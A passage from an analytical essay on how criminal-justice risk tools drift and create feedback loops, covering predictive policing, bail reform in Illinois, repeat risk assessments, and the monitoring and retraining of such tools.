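For the probation service, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5, because raising the score by one point lowers offending by half a point. The condition holds, and the distance from 20% halves each year.

If supervision were much more effective, it might lower offending by 1.2 times the score, though never below zero. A score of 30% would then prevent all offending, so the retrained score would be zero. The service would supervise nobody, 30% would offend, and the score would return to 30%. The service would alternate indefinitely between close supervision and none, even though every retraining was technically correct. Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail in this way if any one of their conditions does not hold. They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low, provided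 the loss does not react too sharply to changes in the data. This gives some reassurance where a tool has little influence.

### What the retraining history can recover

The lost 30% is sometimes recoverable. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) splits the expected outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. For the probation service, the stable signal is 0.30 and the feedback strength is −0.5. Hardt proves that two successive retrainings are enough to determine both numbers.

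The service's first three scores were 30%, 15% and 22.5%. Dividing the second change (+7.5 points) by the first (−15 points) gives the feedback strength, −0.5. The second score minus the feedback strength times the first score is 15 + 0.5 × 30 = 30%, the risk without supervision. The service needs only its old scores for this calculation, which many agencies could keep, and doesn't have to withdraw supervision from anyone. The calculation works even if retraining would never have converged.

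This is a real objection to premise 3, which holds that a system cannot detect and repair all change from its own data, because here a program could find a hidden effect of its own use from its history alone. However, the calculation assumes that the stable signal and the feedback strength stay the same between retrainings. Suppose that, in the second year, the risk without supervision falls from 30% to 26% because young people are offending less. The three scores are then 30%, 15% and 18.5%. The same calculation gives a feedback strength of −0.23 and a risk without supervision of 22%. It understates the risk by four points and makes supervision look about half as effective as it is, and the mistake cannot be detected from the three scores alone. Hardt says that his method no longer isolates the feedback when effects vary over time, unless there are limits on how they can vary. Criminal justice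 data usually contain both kinds of change at once.

Hardt also shows that regularisation, a penalty that pulls every score towards zero, can stop the swings in the second probation service's score. With a moderate penalty, the score would settle at about 11%, which is too low because about 17% of the group would offend. If feedback affects everyone equally, the scores still rank people correctly, which may be all that some agencies need.

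But supervision rarely helps everyone equally. Suppose one group has a 30% risk without supervision and responds as before, while a second group has a 24% risk and does not respond to supervision. With retraining, the predicted risks settle at 20% for the first group and 24% for the second. A service that ranked people by these scores would move its officers from the group that supervision helps to the group that it does not. Hardt's calculation can be done separately for each group, again provided that the effects stay constant, but he derives it for whole populations, and an agency with a few hundred cases a year would be dividing one noisy difference by another.

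### Patrols and the records they create

Patrols can reduce crime, but they can also increase recorded crime, because officers record what they see. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents report to the police. Officers can discover incidents only in the districts they patrol.

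In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but past records happen to show six incidents in North and four in South. Every day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds one incident there. After 30 days the records stand at 36 and 4. North's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 90% because the patrol never went to South. A developer who tested the software on the new records would find its predictions very accurate.

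Ensign and colleagues study a less extreme rule, a lottery in which each district's chance of being patrolled equals its share of the records. They model this as an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a ball picks the district, and if the patrol finds a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the shares eventually settle at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. With starting records of six and four, about a quarter of runs would end with South getting more than half of the patrols. Even a slight difference in crime makes the result worse. If each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the model ends up sending every patrol to the second.

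Ensign and colleagues work through an example from Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The example covers the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents should get 57% of the patrols that the two share, but in the simulation it gets 100%.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records in Oakland with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake models, assumes that each recorded crime temporarily raises the risk of more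 crime in the same place. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeted patrols would find 20% more crime and added the extra incidents to the algorithm's data. The algorithm then predicted that crime would be increasingly concentrated in the areas already being patrolled.

These are simulations, and the technology news organisation The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac used none of the predictions that police had received. The 20% is also an assumption. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it left drug crime out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent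 measure of it, and that the argument applies to any records that represent some places better than others. Both points have some force. The loop should be strongest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which police usually learn about from victims.

### Three repairs for the patrol loop

One repair is to give discovered incidents less weight where police patrol more. Suppose the lottery sends patrols to North on 18 of 30 days and to South on 12, and each patrol finds one incident. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 18/0.6 = 30 and 12/0.4 = 30, so the adjusted counts are equal. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records at random. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the incidents they discover there. When they applied a filter of this kind to PredPol's inputs, without changing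 its code, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates instead of moving further and further from them.

The filter takes little computation, but it discards data and needs an accurate log of where officers went. The Markup asked 38 police departments for such logs, and only one supplied more than two days' worth. Most of the others said that they did not have the data or that it was not public. Reweighting also works only if patrols find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers stop people more readily in North, reweighting does not correct the error. Under the rule that always picks the district with more records, South has no patrols and no incidents to reweight.

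Police can instead rely more on victims' reports, which do not depend on where patrols go. In the Oakland example, the formula of Ensign and colleagues implies that giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight would reduce the first neighbourhood's share of patrols from 100% to about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This is a bigger improvement than their warnings suggest, although PredPol still produced a runaway feedback loop in their simulations even with many reported incidents. The result also depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate everywhere. In a federal survey that The Markup cites, only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Reports also miss offences that have no victim to report them.

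The third option is to send some patrols at random. Suppose coin tosses decided six of the 30 days, with three going to each district, and North got the other 24. The records would then be 33 for North and 7 for South. These totals would still look lopsided, but anyone could see that the number of incidents per patrol was the same in both districts. The drawback is that some officers go where the police expect less crime. The estimate for South would also rest on three days, and because most real patrols find nothing, a department might need months or years to learn much about a quiet area.

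Developers can test such choices before a system is in use. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system and its surroundings many times and ranks the design choices and outside conditions by how much they affect long-term fairness. Predictive policing is one of its three case studies. The simulation needs a model of how people and places respond. Developers usually have to get this model from past data or from discussions with policymakers and others involved, and someone has to judge which simulated scenarios are plausible.

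### How place prediction performed in use

The most favourable evidence comes from a field trial in Los Angeles. Each day, officers received a list of 20 target areas drawn up by either crime analysts or an algorithm, chosen at random. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, crime fell by 7.4% when patrols of average length followed the algorithm's lists and by 3.5% when they followed the analysts' lists. A follow-up found no significant difference between the two methods in the share of arrested people who belonged to minorities. This shows that the software was no worse than the analysts in this respect, but the analysts may have used the same skewed records. Two founders of PredPol were among the researchers in both studies.

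Performative prediction makes such systems hard to evaluate. If police visit a predicted spot and no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) dealt with this by looking only at predictions that no patrol had followed up. This was possible in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police paid for PredPol's software in 2018 but visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Officials said even those visits were coincidences.

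The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions, less than half of one percent, matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The rate was low partly because there were only 336 crimes of the predicted types. If each had fallen in one predicted box, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup considered this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

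The Plainfield data test the forecasts but not the feedback loop, because police did not follow the predictions. There is little evidence on the loop in real use. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. None of the departments it asked could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. A loop occurs only if officers go where the software sends them and find more crime there, and in many departments officers may never have followed the software. The mathematics shows that retraining on patrol data risks a runaway loop, but not that one occurred in these cities.

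PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2023 The Markup reported that the company would close at the end of the year and that its customers were moving to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking had hired Geolitica's engineers and was acquiring some of its intellectual property, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Plainfield had already dropped the software. The police in San Ramon, California, had chosen the cheapest of three subscriptions, which did not include automated predictions.

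### Outcomes that detention hides

In bail decisions, data are missing for people instead of places. A court cannot observe what the defendants it detains would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. This makes errors that lead to release much easier to correct than errors that lead to detention.

Suppose a court automatically detains everyone who scores 35% or more. The 19-year-olds with one past arrest, whose chance of another arrest fell from 40% to 25%, still score 40%. The court therefore detains all of them, which leaves no new outcomes to show during retraining that their risk has fallen. If their risk had instead risen from 25% to 40%, the court would have kept releasing them, and retraining on the extra arrests would have raised their score. Retraining therefore corrects scores that are too low but tends to leave scores that are too high unchanged. A group whose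 risk has fallen stays in detention unless the model can use outcomes from similar people whom the court still releases.

Judges who depart from the score do provide some outcomes, but these can mislead too. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases the 50 who have brought family members to the hearing. Of those, 30% miss their court date, while 70% of the others would have missed theirs. The records show a risk of 30% for this kind of defendant, although the true figure for all 100 is 50%. A court that handed the decision over to a tool trained on these records would release everyone and see far more missed dates than it expected. (Simulations of algorithmic bail release, such as the New York study that Chicago Booth describes, have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.)

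Hardt's method does not solve this problem. His proofs allow a model to change how often each kind of case appears in the data, but they require that no kind disappear entirely. Automatic detention breaks this requirement because the court never sees what people above the threshold would have done if released. The direct remedy, as with patrols, is for the court to release some of these people at random and record what they do. This would produce the missing data, but it would allow some offences that detention would have prevented, and two people with the same score and record would be treated differently by chance. A program could not decide whether such a lottery is acceptable, though it could carry one out.

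### Scoring the same person again

Courts and public services usually assess the same people more than once, and an early decision can affect a later score. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) represents this with the same kind of urn model that Ensign and colleagues use for patrols. In the model, everyone starts with a 50% chance of being classified as high risk. A low-risk classification lowers the chance of a later high-risk one, while a high-risk classification raises it, because detention or a curfew can make a person lose their job and most tools count past convictions.

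After one high-risk classification, the chance of another is 67%, and after two it is 75%. After two low-risk classifications, the chance of a high-risk one is 25%. Two people who began alike can therefore differ by 50 percentage points in their chance of a high-risk classification at their third assessment, purely through luck. Each new assessment changes that chance less than the one before, so the early difference tends to last.

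The usual tests would miss this. Researchers typically validate a tool by scoring people once and counting rearrests over the next year or two. If classification has raised one person's risk to 75% and lowered the other's to 25%, scores of 75% and 25% will pass validation. In Laufer's simulations, a bias between groups that is too small for a single test to detect can become visible after several rounds.

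The model assumes that harsher treatment raises later risk, and this is the assumption that most needs evidence. Laufer offers some from Philadelphia, where longer sentences of confinement led to more incarceration in later cases. But supervision can also help people, as it did in the invented probation service, and then a high score would lower the next one. The urn also ignores the order of events, which matters. The PSA, for instance, has a separate measure for missed court dates in the past two years, so some marks against a person count for less over time. How strong the effect is for any real tool remains an open question, and answering it would require following the same people through several assessments.

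### People who know the rule

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when the people being scored try to influence the result. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, in which people change the facts about themselves when a better result is worth the effort. Their example is a loan applicant who changes how many credit lines he has open without becoming more likely to repay. They show that repeated retraining comes close to the bank's best possible strategy if people's reactions are weak enough. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that most other work in this area starts from what people want, while Perdomo and colleagues assume only that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model.

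A court could meet the same problem. Suppose that 10% of defendants with jobs miss their court dates and 30% of those without jobs do, and that the court's prediction tool accepts an employer's letter as proof of a job. There are 100 defendants of each kind. Defendants learn how the tool works, and 50 of the unemployed ones obtain letters from friends. Now 150 people have letters, and 25 of them miss court (10 with real jobs and 15 without). After retraining, the tool gives everyone with a letter a 17% risk of missing court. That reduces the benefit of a false letter from 20 percentage points to 13, which may discourage a few people, but it also raises the scores of the 100 defendants who told the truth. Further retraining cannot separate the two groups, because their letters look the same in the data, but a clerk could do so by telephoning the employers.

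People who change their behaviour in response to a rule are not always gaming it. If some defendants find real jobs because the rule rewards employment, and steady work helps them turn up to court, the rule has reduced the number of missed court dates. An agency can distinguish such changes from gaming only by tracking outcomes or checking the facts behind the inputs.

Defendants can do little to manipulate tools that rely on age and past convictions, which is one practical argument for simple instruments. Interview answers are easier to change. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms to be rated high risk and receive extra care, and a prisoner who wants a place on a programme could do the same. Offenders can also react to patrols without seeing any score. For example, burglars who notice where police cars wait can work elsewhere. An agency can make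 gaming harder by keeping its rule secret, but defendants then cannot check whether the tool scored them correctly.

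## When law and policy change

A new law usually takes effect on a date announced in advance, which gives agencies time to prepare, but all the data behind their risk tools still comes from the old rules. In *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article, Koepke and Robinson call predictions based on such outdated data "zombie predictions". They focus on the pretrial tools that many US courts adopted as a centrepiece of bail reform. A reform can lower the risk that a released defendant misses court or commits a crime. A model trained on data from before the reform doesn't account for this change, so it may systematically overestimate risk.

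### How a reform makes a score out of date

Suppose, for example, that a court sent no reminders when developers collected their data, and 30 of every 100 released defendants with a certain record missed a court date. Twelve of the 30 had forgotten. The developers' tool gives this record a score of 30%. The court then begins texting every defendant the day before, and ten of the twelve who would have forgotten turn up. The true risk is now 20%, but the defendants' ages and records look the same as before, so the score is still 30%.

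The developers could not have avoided this by adding "received a reminder" to the inputs, because nobody in the old data had received one and a model cannot estimate the effect of something that never varied. The harm comes when a judge acts on the score. If the court detains people who score 25% or above, it now detains some people whose real risk is below that threshold and whom the reminders would have helped.

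However, a bail reform usually has several effects, and some can raise risk. Defendants who have paid money bail lose it if they miss court, so abolishing it removes a reason to appear. Abolition also frees people who could not have paid, and they may differ from those who could in ways their records do not show.

In an early reform of this kind, the chief judge of Cook County, which includes Chicago, ordered judges in 2017 to set bail at amounts that defendants could reasonably pay, as Segal, Johnson and colleagues recount in *Changing Landscapes* (2026). The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice* reports that the share of felony defendants released before trial rose from 77% to 81%. Among those released, the share who missed court rose from 17% to 20%, while the share accused of new crimes stayed at about 17%.

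The extra releases probably do not explain the rise. Of every 100 defendants, about 13 were released and missed court before the order, and about 16 afterwards. If the 77 who would have been free anyway behaved as before, the rise would mean that three of the four additional people released missed court. More likely, risk rose slightly for released defendants in general, perhaps because they had less money at stake. A tool that was perfectly calibrated under the old rules would then have underestimated the risk of missing court by about three percentage points. Koepke and Robinson are right that old records can mislead after a reform, but the resulting predictions can be too low as well as too high.

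### Four kinds of policy change

The repairs an agency must make to its tool depend on what the policy changed. On 18 September 2023, Illinois became the first US state to abolish money bail completely, under the Pretrial Fairness Act. The law's provisions, which Segal and colleagues describe in detail, include examples of four kinds of change.

| What changes | Example from the Illinois Act | What the tool needs |
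|---|---|---|
| What counts as an offence or a failure | An isolated missed court date is not "willful flight" | An edit, if old records can be relabelled; otherwise new outcome data and a new tool |
| Who enters the system | Police must usually issue a citation for minor offences instead of making an arrest | New outcome data, unless reweighting old cases is enough |
| How courts treat them | Judges can no longer set money bail | New outcome data, and a new tool if the effects differ between people |
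| Which errors the public will accept | Prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that detention is necessary | A new threshold |

A change in what counts as an offence is sometimes easy to handle. Suppose 20 of every 100 released people were arrested again, five of them only for possessing cannabis, and the state then legalises possession. Developers can delete those arrests from the old records, refit the model and get a first estimate of 15% without waiting for new outcomes. The Illinois definition of flight is harder to handle because it requires an intention to avoid prosecution, and a court database that records only missed dates doesn't show whether a defendant fled or had a late bus. Someone would have to read the case files or start recording the reason for each missed date.

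Reweighting old cases can correct a tool for covariate shift, but not for a change in who enters the system that depends on facts the tool lacks. Officers use such facts when they decide between a citation and an arrest. Suppose 100 people have identical records, but 60 of them have a 10% risk and the other 40 have a 25% risk. The tool gives all of them the average, 16%. If officers can tell the two groups apart and send the 60 home with citations, those who reach court have a 25% risk but a score of 16%. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the two groups look the same in the data.

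Recalibration may be enough if a new treatment affects everyone about equally. Reminders probably have unequal effects, since they help people who forget but not people who are hiding. The order of the scores then changes too, and the agency needs new weights or a new tool, which takes a lot of data. Portland State University's *Development and Validation of the Oregon Pretrial Release Scales (OPRS)* reports that researchers designing a scale for Oregon's courts started with 84,692 cases and kept 24,438, fewer than three in ten.

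The fourth kind of change can leave the score exactly as it was. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, R the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend, and p the chance of an offence. Detention does less expected harm than release when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, which puts the threshold at

D / (D + R)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If lawmakers come to regard a needless detention as three times as bad as the other harm, it rises to 75%. A programmer can make the change in a minute, but data can't determine how bad each harm is, and someone has to decide what percentage, if any, amounts to clear and convincing evidence. Koepke and Robinson complain that courts already build such moral judgements into the frameworks that turn scores into recommendations, and that these frameworks don't receive proper public scrutiny.

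### Illinois after money bail

Illinois courts have kept using risk tools since the Act. Cook County uses the PSA, the tool from the New Mexico case. The Office of Statewide Pretrial Services, which serves most other counties, uses a revised version of a Virginia instrument. Its template for reports to judges, the *Pretrial Investigation Report*, converts a score out of 14 into one of six levels and prints a failure rate for each, from 6.1% to 37.1%. The template refers readers to a fact sheet that appears to date from June 2019. If the rates come from that sheet, they don't include anyone released under the Act.

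There appears to be no published test of either tool on people released since money bail ended. The only available validation from the state, Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (2020), found moderate evidence that the PSA was valid, but its 6,345 cases date from January 2016 to January 2020, before the reform. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) lists validation studies from across the US and includes none from Illinois, though the list is incomplete because it omits the McLean study. California, by comparison, publishes validations of four tools, including both of those used in Illinois, on the website of the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* programme. Illinois has a public dashboard, but the description in the Office of Statewide Pretrial Services' *Supreme Court Transparency Policy* mentions investigations, supervision, detention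 and court dates, and not outcomes by risk score. Illinois law defines a risk tool as an "empirically validated" instrument, according to FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, but the definition does not say when or where the validation must be done.

Overall outcomes are better documented. *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin, 2024) summarised findings from Loyola University Chicago researchers who are evaluating the Act. Courts had not issued more warrants for missed hearings, and crime had fallen, although Griffin notes that it might have fallen further without the Act. Ten days earlier, the headline of *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) had reported no change in the failure-to-appear rate, but Griffin wrote that the researchers were still working out whether people released without paying were coming to court.

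The caution was justified, because a missed date does not always lead to a warrant. If judges now send a summons where they would once have issued a warrant, the number of warrants can stay level while attendance gets worse. Capitol News Illinois reported that in the first nine months, judges in 75 counties issued such warrants for 5% of more than 28,000 court dates. That rate is per court date, so it cannot be compared with the rates that a risk tool predicts for whole cases. A defendant with four dates and a 5% risk of a warrant at each has about a 19% chance of at least one.

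Courts also began to treat defendants differently in ways that went beyond bail. The Daily Herald reported that after a year, jail populations had fallen by 14% in Cook and its neighbouring counties and by 25% in rural ones, while the number of supervised defendants in 44 counties had risen by 72%. After two years, rural supervision was up by 138%. Loyola's Center for Criminal Justice's *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* attributes much of this growth to the new state pretrial office rather than the Act. According to Griffin's *Our Fifteen Minutes of Fame* (2025), most counties had no pretrial services before that office opened. All 102 have them now. Comparisons of outcomes before and after 2023 therefore measure the combined effect of the Act and the new office.

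The growth in supervision can distort the Virginia tool's results in two ways. The printed failure rates include technical violations, such as a missed appointment with a supervising officer, which a person can commit only if a court has set conditions. The tool also adds two points for anyone already under "active community supervision". Suppose this includes pretrial supervision, and a man awaiting trial on one charge is arrested on another. In a county with no pretrial services, he would score two points for the pending charge, and his report would show a 6.1% failure rate. Under supervision, he would score four points for the same conduct, and his report would show a 9.8% rate.

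The Act also changed what judges must decide. A judge may detain someone only for a risk of willful flight or a "real and present threat" to safety, based on the specific facts of the case. The PSA instead predicts missed court dates and new arrests, and the Virginia rates combine several kinds of failure into one number. In *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, Gouldin (2020) had already criticised most tools for combining the risk of nonappearance with the risk to public safety. Even if a validation on recent cases showed that the scores are accurate, it would not settle how relevant they are to the legal test.

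Judges in one Chicago courtroom seem to have given the scores little weight. Segal and colleagues, who belong to a network that campaigned for the Act, sent volunteers who watched 167 detention hearings in spring 2025, according to WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). About 51 of the defendants had low scores, and judges jailed or electronically monitored about 41 of those. The network concludes that judges are not taking the scores into account as they should. That may be right, but prosecutors had asked for detention in all of these cases, so the low scorers were not typical, and the judges had heard facts that the PSA leaves out. Judges who disregard an outdated score limit the damage it does, whereas if the court had automated the decision, every error in the score would have affected a defendant's case.

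Burns argues in *Equity, but at What Cost?* that limited use of assessment tools may undermine Illinois's reform and that the state should require them. The case for requiring them would be stronger if the state first tested them on people released under the new law.

### Editing a rule and waiting for outcomes

Legislators did not have to wait in this way to change the wording of the state's law on risk tools. An older text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, refers to helping courts in "establishing bail". The 2026 text, from Counsel Stack under the same title, replaces this with "establishing conditions of pretrial release".

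Software that applies a coded rule can change in much the same way. Under the Act, a prosecutor can ask for detention only if the charge is on a list of eligible offences. On the morning a change in the law takes effect, programmers can load the new list into the program that checks charges against it. They may misread the law, as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system did, and coded benefit rules have failed in other ways too. But a lawyer can find a misreading by reading the rule and running test cases before the program is used.

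A learned score needs data from people who have been released under the new rules and whose cases have ended. Collecting enough data can take a long time even when each case is short. To estimate the failure rate at each of the PSA's six levels to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, an agency would need about 680 released people per level if the rate is around 20%, or roughly 4,100 in all if they are evenly spread. McLean County's four years of data contained about 1,600 usable cases a year. At that pace, the county would need more than two and a half years of releases, plus time for the last cases to finish. WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026) reported that McLean officials were planning a study of recidivism in 2026.

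Counties could pool their data to reach a correction sooner. But according to Griffin, prosecutors sought detention in 15% of eligible cases in one Illinois county and 95% in another, so the people released in the two counties are likely to differ. A correction that is accurate statewide could therefore be wrong in both counties.

### Whether causal models can carry a prediction across a reform

An agency that knows what a reform will do may not have to wait for new outcome data. Suppose a randomised trial elsewhere has found that reminders cut missed court dates by a quarter. A court with a 20% rate can then expect 15% from the first day. If ending money bail might add up to three percentage points, as the Cook County figures suggest, the forecast becomes 15% to 18%. The whole range is below 20%, so the court already knows that its old scores are too high. Such a causal model answers part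 of the zombie argument, because the court no longer has to treat the old score as its best estimate.

The calculation depends on the trial's result holding in a different court and on the range for money bail being wide enough. It also needs a list of everything the reform will change. The hardest item to foresee is how people, including officials, will respond to the law.

In 2022, before the Act took effect in Illinois, Loyola researchers sorted arrests from recent years into the new law's categories (Nowicki, 2022, *Contextualizing cash bail's end*). *Pretrial Fairness Act*, by Loyola's Center for Criminal Justice, describes the wider aim of estimating the law's effects on court decisions, release rates and jail populations. Sorting old arrests is a sound way to find out how many people the law makes eligible for detention, but not how often prosecutors will request it. Judges in the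 75 counties granted an average of 63% of requests. At that rate, under the same law, a county with 1,000 eligible cases would detain about 95 people if its prosecutors requested detention in 15% of them, and about 600 if they requested it in 95%.

A simulation could include prosecutors, but its designers would have to assume how prosecutors behave or measure it after the law takes effect. Measuring would be easier if courthouses adopted a reform in random order, because researchers could compare those that had changed with those that had not, and apply the results to the rest. Illinois ended money bail everywhere on the same day, which left no unreformed courts in the state for comparison.

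### Whether a language model can apply the new law

A different objection is that language models can take a rule as text. An agency could give a model the Illinois definition of willful flight and a defendant's file, and ask whether the file meets the definition. If the legislature amended the definition, the agency could paste in the new wording without retraining the model. The model can also handle a phrase like "intentional conduct", which is hard to turn into code. Using the rule as text could remove much of the delay that a learned score involves when the law changes what counts as an offence or who is eligible for detention.

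Existing tests are a poor guide to how often such a model would be wrong. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers that test language-model agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It looked for tests that follow a whole process, use realistic tasks, come from public-sector work or something equally regulated, and report cost and fairness as well as performance. None met every criterion. The standard is demanding, and a test that ignored cost could still show whether a model reads a statute correctly. The review shows that no single one of these tests would give an agency all the information it needs before letting a model decide. It does not show that the models perform badly.

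The criterion about whole processes matters a good deal in a detention hearing. Under the Act, a prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. The proof is evident, or the presumption great, that the defendant committed the offence.
2. The defendant poses a risk of willful flight or a danger to others.
3. No condition of release, or combination of conditions, could mitigate that risk.

A model that was right on each finding 95% of the time would get all three right in about 86% of hearings, if its errors were independent. Testing one finding at a time would not measure how often the model gets all three right.

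The three findings also differ in how far they depend on forecasts. The first concerns the past, and a model can in principle reach it by comparing the evidence with the legal standard. The second is partly a forecast. The third is a forecast about what the defendant would do under conditions that the court has not yet imposed, such as supervision by an office that did not exist in most counties a few years ago. A model can interpret the legal wording correctly and still lack a reliable estimate of how many people on supervision in rural Illinois come back to court. Its training text may include estimates, but much of that text will describe courts that still set money bail, so the model's forecasts could be zombie predictions too. An agency can give the model newer figures once someone has collected them.

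Applying the text and predicting conduct under it are therefore separate tasks, and the Act requires courts to do both in the same hearing. A language model might apply the text better than the courts do. Segal and colleagues' volunteers praised the hearings of late 2023 as careful and individual, but those who watched in 2025 found them less so, although the legal standard was the same. A model given the same text and the same file would be less likely to become less careful in this way, as long as nobody changed the model.

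## Monitoring, retraining and retiring a system

An agency that uses a risk tool for years has to maintain it. Staff first monitor the tool's input data, then wait for outcomes, compare them with the scores, and try to explain any gap. They then recalibrate the scores, retrain the model, restrict what officials use it for, or retire it. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument against full automation are claims about this work, and the argument would fail if software could do all of it.

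| Step | What software can do | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the inputs | Compare this month's cases with the training data | How big a change is worth investigating |
| Wait for outcomes | Match people to arrest or court records | Which outcome to count, and over how long |
| Check scores against outcomes | Calculate calibration and error rates for each group | Which gaps matter most |
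| Find the cause | Test explanations that leave traces in the data | Whether behaviour, enforcement, policy or bad records explain the gap |
| Repair or retire | Adjust scores or refit the model | Who should bear the remaining errors, and whether to keep the tool |

### Watching the inputs

Input checks are the easiest step to automate because they don't require data on outcomes. A common measure, the population stability index, compares each category's current share of cases with its share in the training data. A program multiplies the change in each category's share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results.

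Suppose people under 26 made up 20% of the training data and make up 10% of this year's prisoners. The two terms are −0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.069 for people under 26 and 0.10 × ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.012 for everyone else, so the index is 0.08. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, anything below 0.1 is negligible, so the program would raise no alarm even though the share of young people has halved.

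A more sensitive alarm gives more false alarms. PATTERN, the tool US federal prisons use to predict reoffending, relies on 15 facts about each person. Testing each fact for change every month at the usual 5% significance level would mean 180 tests a year, and about nine would signal a change even if nothing had changed. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth investigating to catch a real change early.

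The meaning of an input can also change while its values look normal. One of PATTERN's inputs is whether a prisoner without a high school diploma is enrolled in a course towards an equivalent certificate. The tool's developers counted people on the waiting list as not enrolled, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). A program cannot detect this difference if its data show only whether a prisoner is enrolled.

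Some records are wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 prisoners' files for its January 2026 report *Federal Prisons*. One prisoner had spent more than 200 days on a waiting list and was then recorded as starting and finishing a programme on the same day, though it usually takes six to nine months. GAO found that records of completed programmes, some of which lower a prisoner's score, were generally accurate, so this case may be unusual. Software could easily flag a one-day completion, but someone would have to ask the prison what had happened.

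### Waiting for outcomes

The wait is longer than it looks, because an agency needs many outcomes and each one takes time. Suppose a tool predicts that 20% of a group will reoffend within three years, and the true figure has risen to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the agency needs this many people with known outcomes:

n = (1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75))² / 0.05² ≈ 530

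An agency that releases 500 people a year takes about 13 months to release 530, and another three years to learn the outcome for the last of them. It therefore takes about four years to find out that its scores are too low, and officials act on those scores throughout. Checking the scores for a minority that makes up a fifth of releases takes more than eight years.

The agency cannot simply use the outcomes recorded so far, because the earliest ones are all failures. A man arrested in his second month is recorded as a failure immediately, while one who stays out of trouble can be counted as a success only after three years.

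One way around this is to check outcomes within a year of release. The National Institute of Justice reports that, among men who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, 28.5% had been arrested again or returned to custody within one year and 46.8% within three, so about 61% of the failures came in the first year. If the same were true of the invented tool, a one-year check would have to distinguish a failure rate of 12% from one of 15%, which takes about 980 people. It would take two years for that many people to be released and another year to follow them up, so the early check saves about a year. It would also miss a change that affected only later reoffending.

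Catalonia's prisons have a slower version of this problem with RisCanvi, the tool they use to reassess prisoners. It predicts whether a person will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Some returns do not count because the person is serving time for a crime committed before their first sentence. Staff have to apply complex legal rules to each case to decide whether a return counts, and they do not do this regularly, so RisCanvi often lacks recent training data, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* explains.

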